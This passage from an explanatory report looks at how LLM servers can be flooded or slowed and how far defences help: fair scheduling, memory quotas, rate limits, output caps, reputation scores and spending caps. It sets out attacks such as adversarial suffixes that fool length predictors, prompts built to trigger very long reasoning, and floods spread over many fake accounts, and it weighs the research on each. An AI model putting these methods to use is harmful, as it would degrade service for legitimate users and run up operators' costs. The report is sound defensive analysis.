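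Two clients might both send 100-token prompts and always have requests waiting. If one gets 10,000-token answers, each of its requests adds 100 + 2 × 10,000 = 20,100 to the counter. If the other gets 200-token answers, each of its requests adds 500. The server will then admit about 40 requests with short answers for every one with a long answer.

The server does not need to predict an answer's length because it counts tokens as it generates them. In one test, a client steadily increased its requests until they exceeded half the server's capacity, but waiting times hardly changed for another client that stayed below half. VTC processed 779 tokens a second on the Chatbot Arena traffic, and enforcing fairness did not reduce throughput. An operator can also give paying customers a larger share by dividing their token counts by a weight.

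Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on how unequal the service can become between two clients who both have requests waiting:

difference in weighted tokens ≤ 2 × max(input weight × longest prompt, output weight × tokens that fit in memory)

The test server had room for 10,000 tokens, so the difference in service between the two clients could never exceed 40,000 weighted tokens, or 20,000 output tokens, however long both had requests waiting. On a card with room for 180,000 tokens, the bound rises to 360,000 output tokens. The paper also proves that a scheduler that always uses available memory and never interrupts an answer cannot guarantee a difference smaller than half the bound.

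The gap arises because VTC controls only who enters next. A client who finds the server empty can fill all of its memory, and later arrivals must then wait for some of those answers to finish. An attacker could do this deliberately. According to Wang and colleagues, fair queueing would remove most of the blocking that Fill and Squeeze causes at the front of the queue, but conversations already in memory would still slow token generation for everyone. They add that enforcing fairness aggressively can starve legitimate users who work with very long texts.

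Fake accounts weaken VTC further. If ten honest users compete with one attacker's 90 accounts, and every account always has requests waiting, the honest users together get a tenth of the server. Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on how long a client with nothing running can wait, but that limit also grows in proportion to the number of other clients.

*Equinox* (2025) argues that token counts are a poor measure of fairness and proposes separate counters for users' experience and the resources they consume. The criticism is reasonable because the data a server reads from memory grows faster than the number of tokens in an answer. VTC can measure usage with a different formula, so the weakness lies more in its usual setting than in the method. More worryingly, the two existing fair schedulers that Bali and colleagues tested still left a client with modest demand waiting a very long time.

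### Memory quotas and spare capacity

A memory quota limits how much of the KV cache one user can occupy, which addresses the problem VTC leaves unsolved. On the card with room for 180,000 tokens, a quota of 36,000 would allow each account one conversation of nearly maximum length, so an attacker would need five accounts instead of one to fill the card. Because that is only a small obstacle, the operator has to apply the quota to the person or company behind the accounts, as Wang and colleagues point out, and this again requires identity checks.

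The quota also stops an honest user from loading a 100,000-token document, even at night when the GPU is idle. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that a quota tightens their fairness bound but can leave memory unused while people wait.

Spare capacity is the only defence that doesn't involve refusing requests. Wang's attack stopped working on eight cards, though only because the researchers didn't strengthen it. The server in the queueing example can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. To stay as fast during a flood of 40 extra requests a second, it needs capacity for 140, which means 40% more hardware that is mostly idle the rest of the time. For a company with DeepSeek's daily bill of $87,072, that would add about $35,000 a day. Few companies would pay this for protection alone, but one that also trains models can use the spare servers for research until an attack comes.

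### When the server guesses which requests are short

Some schedulers serve short requests first, because this reduces the average wait. They have to predict each answer's length from the prompt, which the user writes. *Jumping the Line* (Dai, Shahout and Sharif, 2026) shows that users can exploit this.

Researchers attacked TRAIL, a system that estimates an answer's length from the model's internal state after it has read the prompt. They added a short string of text to each request, chosen to make the estimate as low as possible. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, predicted lengths fell by up to 83.4%, while answers to open-ended questions mostly stayed several hundred tokens long. The altered requests finished up to 1.53 times as fast on average, though some of that gain came from somewhat shorter answers rather than earlier scheduling.

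Other users suffered less than one might expect from the 83.4% figure. In tests on small workloads, each with 20 normal requests and five altered ones, the normal requests took about as long as before on average, but some were noticeably slower, especially when the server could run only 16 requests at once. This is closer to queue-jumping than to an outage, though an attacker could combine it with prompts that draw very long answers, so that those prompts enter the batch first.

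Tricking the length predictor also makes the answers less useful. A language model acting as judge preferred 84% of Llama-3-8B's answers to reference answers, but only 23% when the requests were altered. This wouldn't matter to an attacker who only wants to cause delays. Building the text required full access to the model and its length predictor, but text made for Llama-3-8B also cut the predicted lengths for Mistral-7B by 59% on average, so access to a similar downloadable model may be enough.

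A simple defence is to round the predictions up to coarse steps, so that a small reduction changes nothing. With steps of 128 tokens, the attacker's speed-up fell from 1.42 to 1.25, and the worst delays for other users also shrank. Dai and colleagues also tried a minimum prediction of 120 tokens. This reduced the speed-up from 1.43 to 1.20, but the attack then delayed 59% of normal requests instead of 37%, though each delay was shorter. Both defences discard some of the information that makes predicting lengths useful.

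An optional version of VTC that predicts answer lengths looks harder to cheat. It uses the average length of a client's last five answers as the prediction for the next one, then corrects the counter when the real length is known. A client could send five short requests to lower the prediction, but the correction after the next long answer would remove the advantage.

### The price of a global limit

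The clearest measurement of how much a defence harms legitimate users comes from image recognition. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which a small model on the user's device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. In the attack on a cloud service mentioned earlier, the attacker slightly alters images so that the small model is almost never confident and sends nearly all of them to the cloud.

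The defence, Bounded Escalation, limits each client's cloud requests without trying to recognise altered images. Each client has an allowance of five requests, which refills at 0.69 requests a second. Engineers call this a token bucket, where a token is a permit rather than a piece of text. The defence also closes half of the 64 places in the cloud queue to anonymous clients and serves logged-in clients first. An optional global limit caps requests from all anonymous clients combined at about 15 a second.

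The researchers timed the large model on a real GPU and simulated the queue. In the test below, 12 logged-in and 13 anonymous clients behaved normally, while an attacker sent 25 cloud requests a second from 250 false identities. Delays are 99th percentiles, so one admitted request in a hundred took longer.

| Defence | Delay, logged-in users | Delay, all normal users | Normal anonymous requests refused |
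|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Allowance per client | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for logged-in users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without the global limit | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with the global limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The per-client allowance failed because the attacker had spread the flood across many identities. When the same flood came from only 25 identities, the allowance cut the delay for logged-in users to 252 milliseconds. Giving logged-in users priority protected them by shifting the whole delay to anonymous users, so normal users as a group fared worse than with no defence.

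The global limit finally reduced everyone's delay, but it refused more than half of the legitimate anonymous requests. The 13 normal anonymous clients sent about 6 requests a second to the cloud, and the attacker sent 25. With a limit of 15 a second, the system had to refuse about 52% of the total, and because nothing in it separated legitimate requests from hostile ones, the normal clients lost the same share of theirs.

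The 85 milliseconds covers only accepted requests. Refused users still received an answer from the small model, which was less accurate, and the estimated accuracy for all normal users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. A chatbot would have to send refused users an error message unless its operator kept a smaller model ready.

A global limit alone did nearly as well, with a delay of 94 milliseconds and 51.9% refused. The other measures in Bounded Escalation help mainly when the operator loosens the limit. With the limit at 32 requests a second, Bounded Escalation refused only about 3% of normal anonymous requests and kept the delay for logged-in users at 76 milliseconds, compared with 1,623 under the global limit alone. Anonymous users, however, again waited about 1.7 seconds.

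The defence did less harm when there was no attack, but it still refused about 1.2% of cloud requests and raised the delay for anonymous users from 166 to 260 milliseconds. The simulated cloud processed images one at a time instead of in batches, so these numbers don't apply directly to a chatbot. But any global limit that can't separate an attacker's requests from other users' will also refuse legitimate ones.

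### Limits on what the model writes

The operator can also limit the length of the answer. A hard cap stops the model at a set number of tokens, whatever the prompt. Developers can instead train the model to be brief, or the operator can add an instruction to keep the answer short. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues stress that only the hard cap guarantees an upper bound.

The gentler methods save many tokens on ordinary questions. CoT-Valve, a training method, cut the average reasoning on a set of school maths problems from 741 tokens to 225 and lost less than 0.2% in accuracy. Telling models to reason concisely shortened their responses by about 48%, with almost no loss of accuracy outside mathematics. But a model can ignore an instruction, an attacker may be able to remove or contradict it, and a model trained to be brief may still produce long responses if a prompt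 is designed to make it do so.

A hard cap also stops difficult but legitimate questions. In the ReasoningBomb tests, a cap of 10,000 tokens would have reduced the attack's average output by at least 47%, but it would also have cut off many of the competition maths problems, perhaps before the model had written any answer. Users cut off that early would have waited without getting an answer, and some would try again, which adds load.

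A cap on reasoning can adapt to the question. *Conformal Thinking*, a method the survey covers, stops the model when it seems confident enough or unlikely to benefit from more reasoning. The method's statistical guarantee depends on assumptions that hostile prompts could violate.

The cap's effect also depends on where in the process it applies. Gu and colleagues describe an object detector under an attack that adds phantom boxes. A limit of ten final detections reduced the boxes from 152–300 to 6–8, but the program applied it after comparing all the candidates, so the heavy computation had already happened. Language models mostly avoid this problem because each token they write is one step of work. The cap has to include hidden reasoning tokens, though, and it doesn't reduce the computation needed to read a long prompt.

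A cap doesn't depend on detecting attacks, which is an advantage because ReasoningBomb's prompts got past the three detectors its developers tested at least 98% of the time.

### Scoring users by past requests

*PD³F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines scheduling with a flexible cap. It records each request's running time, memory use, GPU time, and input and output token counts, then compares them with those of normal requests. Each user has a reputation score that falls sharply after a suspicious request and rises after a normal one that uses few resources. The system serves users with the highest scores first and lets the scores of those it hasn't served for a while slowly recover.

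The score also sets how long the user's answers may become:

user's limit = lower limit + (score / starting score) × (system maximum − lower limit)

The lowest limit is twice the length of an average answer. If an average answer has 500 tokens and the system maximum is 8,000, a user with a full score can get 8,000 tokens, one with half the score 4,500, and one with a score of zero 1,000. Once an answer reaches the user's limit, the server makes the end token increasingly likely instead of cutting the answer off, so the text may still finish properly.

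Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on six downloadable models against three attacks, including AutoDoS. Under AutoDoS, a server using the defence completed up to about 500% more normal requests in the same time than a server that handled requests in order of arrival, and about 200% more than one that gave each user a turn. Much of the benefit therefore comes from treating users separately, which VTC also does.

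Without an attack, the server completed more normal requests than it did under first-come, first-served scheduling on four models and fewer on two. Throughput fell most, by 40%, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang and colleagues describe performance without an attack as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

New accounts start with a full reputation, so an attacker could abandon each account once its score had fallen. The system can measure how much computation a request needs only by running it, so every new account can get at least one answer that takes a lot of computation. The experiments didn't include an attacker who exploited either weakness. Scores may also fall for people who regularly ask hard questions, and they have good reason to keep their accounts.

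### Budgets for a whole task

Limiting each request doesn't limit an agent's whole task, as the attack through altered tools showed. Gu and colleagues describe a similar failure in a self-driving car's camera system. A limit inside the part that tracks objects cut the tracking time under attack from 140 to 13 milliseconds. In a different tracker, an earlier step that the limit didn't cover still took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds.

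*Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) recommends rate limits, timeouts and caps on response size at the tool server, along with a budget for how much of the model's context window the tools may fill. Limits at the server are easy to test and hard to get around if the server's owner is honest. In the attack through altered tools, the attacker controls the server and can leave the limits out, so the program that runs the agent has to track usage itself.

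Such a budget would cover the tokens, tool calls, time and money the whole task uses. Helper agents must draw on the same budget, because otherwise an agent could get a new budget each time it delegated work. With a budget of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 16,384 per call, an agent could make three calls of maximum length, and the fourth would stop early.

Stopping an agent halfway can do more harm than cutting off a chat answer, because the agent may have booked the flight but not the hotel, or changed half the files in a program. When the budget is nearly gone, the agent can ask the user for permission to continue. This works if someone is watching, but an agent that runs overnight has to stop or continue without permission.

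### Spending caps and a second provider

A spending cap turns a large bill into an outage. The online shop in the earlier example was losing about $54 an hour. A daily cap of $200 would run out in under four hours, and the chatbot would be unavailable for the other 20. A cap of $10 an hour would limit the daily loss to $240, but the chatbot would work for only about 11 minutes in each hour.

Separate caps for separate uses limit the damage. If the public chatbot has its own key and budget, an attacker who uses up that budget doesn't also disable the tools that the shop's employees use. The cap must also take effect quickly. One victim of key theft was losing $10,000 an hour, so a cap based on billing figures an hour old would have let another $10,000 through. An e-mail alert can't replace a cap, because the spending continues until someone reads the alert and acts on it.

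The usual remedy for an outage at a model provider is to switch to another provider. If each provider is down 1.05% of the time, as Anthropic's API was in early 2026, a company that relies on one loses about 92 hours of service a year. If two providers fail independently, both are down for about one hour a year, but real failures are less independent. On 3 September 2026, a company that had paired Claude with Grok would have lost both within minutes.

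A company that keeps an account with a second provider as a backup has to test its prompts on both models, agree terms with both providers for handling its customers' data, and make sure the second account's rate limit is high enough for all its traffic. Many companies could also switch at the same moment and overload the provider that is still working.

Switching to a second provider doesn't help when the hostile requests come through the company's own chatbot, because the software would forward them to that provider too and the company would receive two large bills. The company could instead fall back to a small model on its own server, with short answers and a strict cap. The answers would be worse, but the server's cost is fixed, so an attacker couldn't run up the bill.
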